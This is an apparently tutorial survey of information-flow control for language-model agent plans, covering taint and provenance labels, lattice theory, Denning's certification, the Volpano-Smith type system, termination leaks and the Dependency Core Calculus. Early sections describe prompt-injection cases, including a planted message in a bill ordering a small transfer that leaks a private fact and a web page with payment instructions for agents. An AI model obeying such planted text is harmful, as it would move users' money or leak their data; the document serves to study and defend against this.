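# Formal semantics for the plans that language-model agents write: calculi and type systems for taint and provenance

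## Agent plans, taint and provenance: the ideas needed

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools to act on what the model returns. A tool is an ordinary function that accesses or changes something outside the model, for example by reading a file, searching a mailbox or making a bank transfer. In many agents the model chooses one tool at a time. In others it writes a short program, called a plan, which an interpreter runs.

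When an agent's behaviour takes the form of a program, the theory of information flow applies to it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have designed rules that track which inputs may have influenced a value and which outputs that value reaches, and they later learned to prove that such rules miss nothing. The early proofs assumed that the whole program exists before it runs, but agents often generate new code partway through a task, after reading data that a stranger wrote. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have been trying to determine whether a proof can cover such agents too.

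### From a request to a plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic cycle. The harness, which is the code around the model, sends the model the user's request with a description of each tool and its parameters. The model replies with text for the user or with a tool call. A tool call is also text, in a fixed format that names a function and gives its arguments. The harness parses the call and decides whether to run the function. It then appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model replies without a tool call.

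An agent that works from plans asks the model for a whole program instead. The plan language is the language of that program, together with the interpreter or type checker that handles it. Here is an invented plan for the request "please pay the December bill":

```
1  bill    = read_file("bill-december.txt")
2  iban    = ask_model("Which account number does this bill give?", bill)
3  amount  = ask_model("What total does this bill give?", bill)
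4  balance = get_balance()
5  if amount > balance / 2:
6      note = "large"
7  else:
8      note = "normal"
9  send_money(iban, amount, note)
```

The model that wrote these lines has not seen the bill. Lines 2 and 3 pass the bill to another model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. Designers call this split between a planning model and a reading model the dual-LLM pattern. Line 9 pays the bill and puts the note in the subject line, where the payee can read it.

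### How a bill becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model obeys as an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with attacks planted in the data. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file lists a car rental at 98.70 and an account number. A message to GPT-4 from "Emma Johnson" follows, ordering it to first transfer 0.01 to a different account, with the name of the user's music streaming service in the subject line. This tiny transfer is meant to leak a private fact from the user's account history.

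Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Forcepoint found a web page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Neither Forcepoint nor Google, which ran its own scan, saw signs of a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

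In the one-tool-at-a-time cycle, the planted message enters the same conversation from which the model picks its next action, so the model may simply follow it. The plan above is more resistant because the planning model fixed the sequence of tool calls before anyone opened the file, so no wording in the bill can add a second `send_money`. But the bill's text can still determine what the reading model answers on line 2. A planted sentence such as "our account number has changed" might be enough to send the user's money to a thief, even though the plan runs exactly as written.

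### Why track origins

Filtering out malicious text is an unreliable defence against prompt injection, for two reasons that David C gives in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next token from a single sequence with no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a sentence that a filter blocks. Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence support his argument. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues got past all eight injection defences they tried, more than half the time in each case.

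Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within fifteen attempts as 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser test scenarios, though Anthropic's system card also reports 3.70% in an evaluation without the added safeguards. These rates may well be low enough for an agent that only summarises web pages. They are less reassuring for an agent with access to a bank account, because an attacker can easily plant the same text in many places, and a low success rate for known attacks does not guarantee a low rate for new ones. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said prompt injection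 was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The alternative is to record where the text came from instead of judging what it says. An attacker can word a bill however they like but cannot change the fact that the harness read it from that file. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents this as the more principled defence, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks it into three steps: labelling each piece of data as it enters, carrying the labels over to anything derived from it, and checking them before every tool call. The check is ordinary code, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the bill is.

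### Sources, sinks and flows

A source is a point where labelled data enters a program. The plan's two sources are the file on line 1 and the bank balance on line 4. A sink is a point where the interpreter checks an action against labels. The sink in this plan is `send_money` on line 9.

Information moves between them by two routes. The account number travels by an explicit flow, in which each step copies data or computes with it. The contents of the file go into `bill` and from there into a prompt, and the model's answer goes into `iban` and on to the bank. Nobody can say precisely which words of a prompt shaped an answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. They call this sound but possibly over-conservative, and they mention work by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from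 those alone.

Lines 6 and 8 set the note to fixed words that the planning model wrote, and neither word contains anything from the bill or the account. Yet a payee who receives "large" learns that the bill exceeds half of the user's balance. This is an implicit flow, in which data influences a value through the choice of branch. A tracker that follows only copying and computation would miss it.

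### Four labels and how they combine

A label is a set of marks on a value that records how secret or untrusted the value's origins are. Two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, are enough for the plan. They give four possible labels: {}, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. The empty label means trusted and public. Garby and colleagues write labels as sets like these, while Costa and colleagues write them as pairs with the same structure.

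When a value derives from two others, it takes the join of their labels, written ⊔. For these labels the join is set union, so {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S}. The order between labels, written ⊑ and read "may flow to", is set inclusion. Data labelled {U} may flow to a place that accepts {U} or {U, S}, but not to one that accepts only {} or {S}. Neither {U} nor {S} may flow to the other. A partially ordered set of labels in which any two have a least label above both is a join-semilattice, usually called a lattice in the literature.

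Rules for secrecy and for trust both use a mark on a value to restrict where it may go. Secret data must not reach the public, and untrusted data must not reach a decision that needs trust. Trusted data may flow to untrusted places because the trust rule restricts only untrusted data.

Let the bill be untrusted and, to keep things simple, public, since the company that wrote it knows what it contains. Let the balance be trusted and secret. The rest is arithmetic:

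| Value | How it arises | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `"bill-december.txt"` | the planning model wrote it into the plan | {} |
| `bill` | source on line 1 | {U} |
| `iban` | model's answer to a trusted question about `bill` | {} ⊔ {U} = {U} |
| `amount` | model's answer to a trusted question about `bill` | {} ⊔ {U} = {U} |
| `balance` | source on line 4 | {S} |
| `amount > balance / 2` | comparison | {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S} |
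| `note` | fixed word, assigned under that comparison | {} ⊔ {U, S} = {U, S} |

For the last row, the interpreter must also store the label of the data that determined which branch to take. This is called the program-counter label, or pc. While line 6 or line 8 runs, the interpreter joins the pc to the label of each value the branch assigns.

Suppose the bank tool accepts only trusted data for the recipient and the amount, and only public data for the subject line. The check then rejects the plan because of both `iban` and `note`. Rejecting `note` is right, because the subject line would have leaked a fact about the balance. Rejecting `iban` blocks a thief's account number, but it also blocks the honest one, even though the user asked the agent to pay whomever the bill names. Such requests are common. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies AgentDojo's tasks by what the user leaves unspecified, and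 it lists the bill payment among those where the data must supply a parameter. Another task in the same suite tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them, so the data determines even which action to take. Strict tracking makes both tasks impossible until somebody deliberately decides to trust a tainted value.

Labels can also take more than two values. In Microsoft's post, a label is a set of permitted readers. Suppose Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. If an agent reads both emails, only people allowed to read both may read its reply. The emails are labelled {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}, which have only Alex in common, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own. The join here is intersection, because each further source can only shrink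 the audience.

### Taint and provenance

Taint is a coarse label. The {U} on `iban` means only that untrusted data may have influenced the value; an account number from a random web page would have the same label. Provenance records which sources a value came from and, in richer forms, the steps that produced it from them. With provenance, `iban` could be labeled with the source `bill-december.txt`, and a policy could allow payment only if the account number came solely from the file the user named.

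*Agent-Sentry* (2026) contains a very similar worked case. A file contains an electricity bill for 156.90 euros, a record traces the recipient, amount and subject of `send_money` to `read_file`, and the verdict is to allow the payment. The verdict depends both on these origins and on a judgement that the file is plain description with no commands in it, which is the kind of judgement about content that tracking origins was meant to avoid.

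The boundary between taint and provenance is not sharp. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a "taint tracker" that keeps a set of record identifiers, so that a summary of two records needs authorisation for both before it leaves the system. Such sets also form a lattice, with union as the join, and the arithmetic of the table applies unchanged. Policies are harder to handle when they use metadata that does not reduce to a lattice order. *SPA* (2026) acknowledges that richer metadata can express constraints that a comparison of labels cannot, but points out that the guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

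### How to read a rule

A calculus here is a programming language small enough to reason about in full. It consists of a short grammar of expressions and a rule for what each one does. The best-known is the lambda calculus, which has only variables, functions and the application of functions to arguments. Garby and colleagues extend it with labels and a conversation with a model.

An evaluation rule describes what happens when an expression runs. This one, simplified from their calculus, covers an expression $e$ to which the programmer has attached a label $\ell$:

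$$\frac{e \;\Downarrow\; \ell' : v}{(\ell : e) \;\Downarrow\; (\ell \sqcup \ell') : v}$$

The horizontal line means "if what is above holds, then what is below holds too", and the arrow means "evaluates to". So if $e$ evaluates to a value $v$ with label $\ell'$, then $e$ marked with $\ell$ evaluates to the same value, labelled with the join of $\ell$ and $\ell'$. On line 1 of the plan, $\ell$ would be {U}. If the file's contents already carried {S}, the result would carry {U, S}. Attaching a label can add marks but never remove them. The full rule also tracks the pc, the conversation and the probability of each model response.

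A typing rule assigns a label to an expression before anything runs. For the comparison on line 5 it could look like this:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e_1 : \ell_1 \qquad \Gamma \vdash e_2 : \ell_2}{\Gamma \vdash (e_1 > e_2) : \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2}$$

$\Gamma$ is a table that lists the label of each variable, and $\vdash$ means "lets us conclude". By convention, the label now goes to the right of the colon. The rule means that if, given the table, $e_1$ has label $\ell_1$ and $e_2$ has label $\ell_2$, then the comparison has the join of both labels. The rule contains no numbers, so a type checker can work out {U, S} for line 5 without knowing the balance. The type checker also examines both line 6 and line 8, whereas a monitor, which is an interpreter that tracks labels during the run, examines only the branch that the run takes.

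### What "sound" means

A set of rules is sound when it never misses a flow that the stated guarantee covers, so what soundness rules out depends on the guarantee. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference, which means that if a result carries a given label, only inputs at or below that label have influenced it. (Like most such theorems, theirs sets aside what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes.) That guarantee covers the note. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows. Rules could give `note` the label {} and let the hint about the balance through, yet still be sound for explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues chose this property because, they argue, noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret.

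Soundness allows false alarms. If line 8 also assigned "large", the note would reveal nothing, but the rules above would still label it {U, S} and stop the payment. Designers accept false alarms because no general method can recognise every harmless program, and much of the work in this field aims to reduce them.

A soundness proof also does not show that the labels at the sources are correct. Microsoft and GitHub's joint prototype labels files from private repositories as trusted. If an attacker gets text into a private repository, the prototype labels that text as trusted too, and the rules, even when applied correctly, treat it as trusted data.

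## 1974–1996: from a lattice of labels to a type system with a proof

The labels in the bill-paying plan come from work on military and time-sharing computers. Access controls on those machines governed who could open a file, but not where its contents went afterwards. As a result, a process with top-secret clearance could apparently write what it had read into an existing unclassified file on ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that already used security labels. Denning (1976) pointed this out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, based on the system's published description.

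### Why labels form a lattice

In Denning's model, each object, such as a file or variable, has a security class, her term for a label. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the policy forbids.

Most of the lattice structure follows from requiring a consistent policy. Suppose a policy allows `b := a` and `c := b` but forbids `c := a`. A program can evade the ban by moving the data in two steps, so the order ⊑ must be transitive. Or suppose the policy allows `c := a + b` but forbids `c := a`. A program can evade this ban by setting `b` to 0, so the label of a result must lie above the labels of both operands. If `a` and `b` may each flow to `c`, a program can copy them separately into variables with `c`'s label and combine them there, so the result's label need not be higher than `c`'s. The label of a result is therefore the least label above both operands'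 labels, which is their join ⊔.

Denning also assumes that there are finitely many labels, including a lowest label appropriate for constants. Any two labels then have a greatest label below both, called the meet and written ⊓. For sets of marks, the meet is intersection, so {U} ⊓ {U, S} = {U}.

### The program-counter label

Implicit flows are harder to catch, because the program never copies the data that leaks. Denning credits the solution to Fenton, who in the early 1970s designed an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine and attached a label to its program counter, the register that holds the machine's place in the program. On entering a branch, the machine saves the current pc on a stack and replaces it with pc ⊔ (label of the condition). On leaving, it restores the old pc. Before storing a value computed from $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in a variable $b$, it checks that

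$$\ell(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(a_n) \sqcup pc \;\sqsubseteq\; \ell(b),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the label of $x$. If the check fails, the machine skips the assignment.

This works when each variable keeps one label throughout the run. When labels change with the contents, as they did for `note` in the bill-paying plan, it can miss a leak through a branch that the run does not take. A short program by Fenton demonstrates this.

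Denning saw another weakness in checking at run time. A program that can read a secret might attempt forbidden operations so that its owner could work out the secret from the record of aborted steps. A compiler that rejects the program before it runs removes this channel.

### Checking the text of a program

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, turned the model into a procedure that a compiler could run while parsing. The programmer declares a fixed label for each variable. The compiler then works upwards from the smallest parts of the program:

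| Program part | Label the compiler gives it | What the compiler checks |
|---|---|---|
| expression `e` | join of the labels of its variables | nothing |
| `x := e` | label of `x` | label of `e` ⊑ label of `x` |
| `c1; c2` | meet of the two labels | nothing further |
| `if e then c1 else c2` | meet of the two labels | label of `e` ⊑ that meet |
| `while e do c` | label of `c` | label of `e` ⊑ label of `c` |

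The label of a statement is thus the meet of the labels of all the variables it may assign. The compiler uses no pc. It compares the condition's label once with the label of the statement the condition guards, whereas Fenton's machine carries the condition's label to each assignment.

In their worked example, a loop reads a hundred yes-or-no flags from a public file and a hundred numbers from a confidential one. It counts the flagged numbers in a public variable and adds them up in a confidential one. The compiler accepts `if flag` because the flag is public and may influence both variables. If the flags had come from the confidential file, the compiler would have rejected the program, because the public count would reveal how many flags were yes.

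Some false alarms are unavoidable. To judge `if f(x) halts then y := 0` correctly for an arbitrary `f`, a compiler would have to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Denning and Denning therefore settle for the flows that the text specifies, whether or not a run can ever cause them. Their compiler may reject

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

because of the flow from `z` to `y`, although no run reaches that assignment.

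They do prove, by induction on the structure of programs, that the compiler certifies a program only if every flow the program specifies is permitted. But their definition of a specified flow already assumes that conditions influence assignments and that operands influence results. Nobody had yet shown that a secret could affect an ordinary run only in these ways. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine wrote that Denning had given "intuitive arguments only" for soundness.

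Two groups had tried to prove the compiler's check correct by comparing it with an interpreter that tags every value as the program runs. Volpano and colleagues considered this circular, because the interpreter updates its tags by Denning's own conditions. If those conditions failed to cover a kind of flow, neither the compiler nor the interpreter would detect it, and the proof would still succeed.

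### Noninterference

A proof that escapes this circle needs a definition of leaking that does not mention tags at all. Goguen and Meseguer supplied one in 1982, for systems whose users issue commands. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on their paper, gives the formal version, which deletes commands from a history. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands, and let $w \setminus G$ be the same sequence without the commands of group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with group $G'$ if, for every $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$,

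$$\text{output}(u, w) = \text{output}(u, w \setminus G).$$

A program that runs from start to finish has no users issuing commands, so the definition changes shape. *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* gives the usual version: if two starting states agree on all public variables, the states in which the two runs end agree on them too. More generally, fix an observer's label $\ell$ and call a variable visible if its label is at or below $\ell$. Write $\mu \sim_\ell \nu$ when the memories $\mu$ and $\nu$ agree on every visible variable. A program satisfies noninterference if, for every $\ell$,

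$$\mu \sim_\ell \nu \quad\text{implies}\quad \mu' \sim_\ell \nu',$$

where $\mu'$ and $\nu'$ are the memories after running the program from $\mu$ and $\nu$.

Suppose the payee of the bill is an observer at {U}, who may see untrusted data but not secrets. If the plan runs twice on the same 80-euro bill, once with a balance of 100 euros and once with 10,000, the payee receives "large" the first time and "normal" the second, so the plan fails the test. The definition also covers trust. An observer at {S} sees only trusted variables, and the recipient of the payment ought to be one of them. If two runs differ only in the text of the bill, noninterference requires the same recipient in both, so no wording of the bill could redirect the money.

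### The typing rules

Volpano and colleagues turned Denning and Denning's checks into typing rules for a language of integers, variables, assignments, conditionals and loops. The language has no input or output commands, so a program reads its input from some variables and leaves its results in others.

An expression has a label as its type. A command has a type of the form $\ell\ \text{cmd}$, which means that every variable it assigns has a label at or above $\ell$. With small changes of notation, these are the rules for assignment and sequence:

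$$\frac{\Gamma(x) = \ell \qquad \Gamma \vdash e : \ell}{\Gamma \vdash x := e \,:\, \ell\ \text{cmd}}
\qquad
\frac{\Gamma \vdash c_1 : \ell\ \text{cmd} \qquad \Gamma \vdash c_2 : \ell\ \text{cmd}}{\Gamma \vdash c_1; c_2 \,:\, \ell\ \text{cmd}}$$

And for the conditional and the loop:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : \ell \qquad \Gamma \vdash c_1 : \ell\ \text{cmd} \qquad \Gamma \vdash c_2 : \ell\ \text{cmd}}{\Gamma \vdash \text{if } e \text{ then } c_1 \text{ else } c_2 \,:\, \ell\ \text{cmd}}
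\qquad
\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : \ell \qquad \Gamma \vdash c : \ell\ \text{cmd}}{\Gamma \vdash \text{while } e \text{ do } c \,:\, \ell\ \text{cmd}}$$

The same $\ell$ appears throughout each rule, which looks far too strict, since it seems to forbid copying public data into a secret variable. Two further rules provide the slack:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : \ell \qquad \ell \sqsubseteq \ell'}{\Gamma \vdash e : \ell'}
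\qquad
\frac{\Gamma \vdash c : \ell\ \text{cmd} \qquad \ell' \sqsubseteq \ell}{\Gamma \vdash c : \ell'\ \text{cmd}}$$

The type checker may raise the label of an expression, because treating public data as secret is safe. It may lower the label of a command, because a command that assigns only to variables at or above {U, S} also assigns only to variables at or above {U}.

Later papers often write $pc \vdash c$ for "command $c$ is safe to run when the program-counter label is $pc$". Only the notation differs, and $pc$ corresponds to the command's type.

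### The bill in the small language

The language has no strings, no division and no calls to a model. So let `bill` hold the total that the reading model found, let 1 stand for "large" and 0 for "normal", and double the amount where the plan halved the balance:

```
1  amount := bill;
2  if balance < amount + amount
3      then note := 1
4      else note := 0
```

The table $\Gamma$ gives `bill` and `amount` the label {U}, `balance` the label {S}, and `note` the label {U, S}. For now the note stays in the user's own records.

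Line 1 copies a {U} value to a {U} variable, so its type is {U} cmd. In the comparison on line 2, the checker raises both sides to {U, S}, the lowest label they can share. A constant may have any label, so lines 3 and 4 both have type {U, S} cmd. The condition and both branches now have the label {U, S}, so the conditional rule gives the whole `if` the type {U, S} cmd. To join the `if` to line 1, the checker lowers its type to {U} cmd. The program is well typed, and its type means that it assigns to no variable with a label below {U}.

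In the bad variant, lines 3 and 4 assign to `subject`, the line that the payee reads, which has the label {U}:

```
2  if balance < amount + amount
3      then subject := 1
4      else subject := 0
```

Each branch on its own is fine and has type {U} cmd. The checker can lower that type but not raise it. The condition has the label {U, S}, which the checker can raise but not lower. The conditional rule needs one $\ell$ for both, with

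$$\{U, S\} \sqsubseteq \ell \sqsubseteq \{U\},$$

and there isn't one, so the checker rejects the program.

Splitting the leak into two steps does not help an attacker. If the program computes `note` as before and then runs `subject := note`, the assignment rule rejects the second step because {U, S} is not at or below {U}.

### Why the rules are sound

Volpano and colleagues proved noninterference for well-typed programs. If a well-typed program starts from two memories that agree on everything visible at $\ell$, and both runs finish, then the final memories also agree on everything visible at $\ell$. The semantics is ordinary, and memory contains integers and no labels.

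The proof uses two lemmas named after older rules for military systems. The first, simple security, is that if an expression $e$ has type $\ell'$, every variable in $e$ has a label at or below $\ell'$. The second, confinement, is that if a command $c$ has type $\ell'\ \text{cmd}$, every variable that $c$ assigns has a label at or above $\ell'$. Both follow from the typing rules by a short induction.

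The main proof is an induction on the steps of one of the two runs. For an assignment `x := e`, it doesn't matter what either run stores if `x` is invisible to the observer. If `x` is visible, the typing rule gives `e` the same label as `x`, so by simple security `e` reads only visible variables. Those variables have the same values in both memories, so both runs store the same number in `x`.

For a conditional, let $\ell'$ be the label that the condition and the branches share. If $\ell' \sqsubseteq \ell$, the condition reads only visible variables, so both runs take the same branch, and the induction hypothesis applies to that branch. Otherwise the runs may take different branches, but by confinement both branches assign only to variables at or above $\ell'$. None of these variables is visible, because a visible one would imply $\ell' \sqsubseteq \ell$. Neither run therefore changes anything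 the observer can see.

Loops work in much the same way. When the observer cannot see the condition, one run may iterate three times and the other fifty, but neither assigns to a visible variable. *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (Snelting and Wasserrab, 2008) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem for a simple language with loops.

Because the theorem is about ordinary runs, it can also justify rules that look unsafe. Suppose a program branches on a secret, and each branch creates a temporary public variable, set to 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Information about the secret flows into that variable, but Volpano and colleagues can accept the program because the variable disappears at the end of the branch and the branch can't assign to any public variable that outlives it. Denning and Denning's conditions alone would not justify this exception.

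Volpano and colleagues also name two additions that would break the theorem, and agents need both. The first is an operator that declares an untrusted value trusted. Without it, the agent cannot pay the account listed in the bill. The second is randomness, because if a program stores a random number in a public variable, two runs from identical memories can end differently although nothing has leaked. A language model that samples its replies has the same effect, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities of results instead of single results.

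### What a program reveals by not finishing

The condition that both runs finish makes the guarantee termination-insensitive. The rules accept this program, in which `skip` does nothing:

```
if secret = 0 then (while true do skip);
public := 0
```

Whenever the program finishes, `public` is 0, so the theorem holds. But someone who sees the program hang learns that the secret is 0. Researchers long accepted this leak because it seemed to reveal at most one bit per run, namely whether the program finished.

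In 2008, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that the one-bit argument fails once a program can produce output along the way:

```
for i = 0 to max
    output i on a public channel
    if i = secret then (while true do skip)
```

The observer sees 0, 1, 2 and so on until the output stops, and the last number is the secret. The rules still accept the program because the outer loop's condition does not use the secret and the inner `if` assigns and outputs nothing. The 1996 theorem does not usefully apply to the program, since it covers only pairs of runs that finish and every run with a secret in range hangs.

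Askarov and colleagues therefore defined a version of the guarantee for programs with output. Under this version, when a deterministic program's public inputs are fixed, changing the secret may cut the sequence of outputs short but may not change any output in it. They proved that the typing rules, extended with a rule for output, enforce this guarantee.

The definition also limits how fast a program can leak. An observer who waits for up to $t$ outputs can distinguish at most $t + 1$ cases, one for each place where the sequence might stop. A secret of $N$ bits has $2^N$ possible values, so a program that always reveals it needs at least $2^N - 1$ outputs. If all values are equally likely, watching $t$ outputs improves the chance of guessing the secret by at most $t / 2^N$.

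These limits protect long random keys but not short secrets. Askarov and colleagues wrote the program in FlowCaml, a language with a type checker of this kind, and replaced the printing with a faster write to shared memory. The program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds on a 3 GHz machine. They estimated that a credit card number would take about eighteen and a half days, and considered a 128-bit key infeasible to leak this way. A bank balance has far fewer likely values than a card number. An agent's tool calls are much slower than writes to memory, but a plan that stops before its last payment can reveal whether the balance exceeds 1,000 euros, which is only one bit.

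A crash can leak a secret just as an endless loop can. Denning and Denning had described a similar program in 1977. It repeatedly adds a secret number `x` to a sum and writes a counter to a public file after each addition, until the sum overflows and the resulting trap halts the program. Dividing the largest number the machine can store by the last counter value gives roughly `x`. They proposed disabling all such traps except those that the program handles explicitly, so that the compiler could check the handlers too.

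Endless loops have no equally simple remedy. A checker would have to prove that loops finish, which is difficult, or forbid every loop whose condition depends on a secret, which Askarov and colleagues call draconian. They say that termination-insensitive checks are popular because such checks allow many useful programs.

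## 1996–2013: functions, dependency and calculi for provenance

The language that Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved sound stores integers and has no functions. Plans need functions. A plan that applies the same steps to every bill in a folder passes those steps around as a function, and when an agent asks the model for new code partway through a task, the reply may be a function that the plan can store, pass on or call. Functions are harder to label than integers, because a function carries information both in what it returns and in which function it is. Take

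```
f = if balance > 1000 then (λx. 1) else (λx. 0)
```

where `λx. 1` is the function that takes any `x` and returns 1. Before anyone calls `f`, it already holds a fact about the balance, and the first call reveals it.

### Labels on terms

One early solution came from work on Vesta, a tool for building large programs that ran build scripts in a functional language. The scripts called compilers, so repeating a call was slow. If g(1, 2) returned 7 without using its first argument, the interpreter could return 7 for g(5, 2) from its cache. In *Analysis and Caching of Dependencies*, Abadi, Lampson and Levy (1996) showed how to find which arguments a result depends on by attaching labels to parts of a lambda term and tracking them through evaluation.

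They write a term $a$ with label $e$ as $e{:}a$. Besides the ordinary rule for calling a function, their calculus needs one new rule:

$$(e{:}b)(a) \;\to\; e{:}(b(a))$$

If the function has a label, the result of the call gets it too, which takes care of `f`. The calculus represents true and false as functions that pick the first or the second of two arguments, so a rule for conditionals follows from the same line:

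$$\text{if } (e{:}a) \text{ then } b \text{ else } c \;\to\; e{:}(\text{if } a \text{ then } b \text{ else } c)$$

An implicit flow therefore needs no separate program-counter label. In one of their examples,

$$(\lambda x.\, \text{if } e_0{:}x \text{ then } e_1{:}y \text{ else } e_2{:}z)(e_3{:}\text{true}) \;\to^*\; e_0{:}e_3{:}e_1{:}y.$$

The arrow with a star stands for any number of steps. The result $y$ carries $e_3$, the label of the condition's value, although it copies nothing from that value. It does not carry $e_2$, because the run never used $z$. Abadi and colleagues prove that changing only the parts of a term whose labels are missing from the result leaves the result the same, so $z$ could be anything here. This property is close to noninterference, but it starts from one actual run, and the interpreter can use it to identify which inputs did not matter in that run.

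Fenton's program leaked information past a machine that tracked labels at run time by relying on a variable that a skipped branch would have assigned. The lambda calculus has no assignments, so a conditional only returns a value, and that value gets the condition's label whichever branch runs. LLMbda, the calculus Garby and colleagues built for agents in 2026, also labels values and propagates the labels at every step.

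The order of evaluation affects what counts as a dependency. Most languages evaluate an argument before calling the function, so even a function that ignores its argument depends on whether evaluating that argument terminates. For such languages, Abadi and colleagues add a rule that keeps the argument's label on the result. Their guarantee then covers termination, which the 1996 typing theorem leaves out, but every call now passes on its argument's label, even when the function ignores the argument. Heydon, Levin and Yu, in *Caching Function Calls Using Precise Dependencies*, later described a working build language whose interpreter records the values each function call depends on.

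### Labels in the types of functions

*The SLam Calculus* (Heintze and Riecke, 1998) showed how a type checker can label a function without running it. Its type system tracks the creators and readers of each value. It also tracks *indirect* creators and readers, who influence the value or learn from it through the choice of branch or through other agents' actions. In the bill-paying plan, the planning model is the note's direct creator because it wrote the words "large" and "normal". The company that wrote the bill is an indirect creator of the note, and the payee who sees the note is an indirect reader of the balance.

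A lecture by Zdancewic gives a simpler version with one label per type. Every type, including a function type, carries a label on the outside, and a function's result type carries one of its own. The rule for calling a function joins them:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash f : (s \to t^{\ell'})^{\ell} \qquad \Gamma \vdash a : s}{\Gamma \vdash f(a) : t^{\ell' \sqcup \ell}}$$

Here $s$ is the labelled type of the argument, and $t^{\ell'}$ is the type $t$ with label $\ell'$. For the function `f` above, 1 and 0 are constants, so $\ell'$ is {}. The choice between the two functions depended on the balance, so $\ell$ is {S}, and every result of `f` has the label {S}. Likewise, if a model writes a function after reading the bill, the function has the label {U}, and so does everything it returns.

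For a public boolean result, noninterference means the same as before. When the result is a function, it is less clear what it means for two runs to agree, since two functions with different text may behave alike. *Modalities, Cohesion, and Information Flow* (Kavvos, 2018) treats two functions as indistinguishable to an observer if they send indistinguishable inputs to indistinguishable outputs.

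### The Dependency Core Calculus

Several other program analyses determine what a result depends on. Slicing finds the parts of a program that affect a given result. Binding-time analysis finds the parts that a compiler can run early because they do not use inputs that arrive late. In *A Core Calculus of Dependency*, Abadi, Banerjee and colleagues (1999) argued that all of these analyses track the same kind of dependency. They translated existing calculi for each purpose into one small calculus, the Dependency Core Calculus (DCC).

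DCC extends a calculus that Moggi had designed for side effects such as exceptions and input. Moggi's calculus puts computations in a wrapper type and provides no general function for taking a value out of it. As Choudhury (2022), in *Monadic and Comonadic Aspects of Dependency Analysis*, explains, secrecy works in the same way, since a program should have no useful function from secret data to public data. DCC has one wrapper $T_\ell$ for each label $\ell$. If $e$ has type $s$, then $\eta_\ell\, e$ has type $T_\ell(s)$. The only way to use the contents is `bind`:

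$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : T_\ell(s) \qquad \Gamma, x : s \vdash e' : t \qquad t \text{ is protected at } \ell}{\Gamma \vdash (\text{bind } x = e \text{ in } e') : t}$$

The term unwraps $e$, calls the contents $x$, and continues with $e'$. Inside $e'$, $x$ is an ordinary value that the program can use freely. All the security is in the third condition, which restricts the type of what comes out. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Liberalizing Dependency*, sets out which types are protected at $\ell$:

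- `unit`, the type with only one value, always is, because its value conveys nothing.
- A pair type is if both of its parts are.
- A function type $s \to t$ is if $t$ is.
- $T_{\ell'}(s)$ is if $\ell \sqsubseteq \ell'$ or if $s$ is already protected at $\ell$.
- A sum type, whose values come in two cases, never is, because seeing which case a value belongs to reveals something.

Booleans are the simplest sum type, with true as one case and false as the other. Suppose `large` has type $T_{\{S\}}(\text{bool})$ and records whether the bill exceeds half of the balance. (Leave the bill's own label aside for a moment.) The checker rejects both of these terms:

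```
bind y = large in y
bind y = large in (if y then true else false)
```

The first leaks by an explicit flow and the second by an implicit one, but the checker does not need to distinguish them. Both have type `bool`, which is not protected at {S}. Wrapping the result repairs them:

```
bind y = large in η{S} y
```

This term has type $T_{\{S\}}(\text{bool})$, which is protected at {S}. To bring the bill's label back in, the program unwraps two values and wraps the comparison once:

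```
bind a = amount in
  bind b = balance in
    η{U,S} (b < a + a)
```

The inner `bind` requires a result type protected at {S}, and the outer one requires protection at {U}. The label {U, S} satisfies both. The earlier type systems computed this join explicitly, whereas in DCC it follows from the two side conditions.

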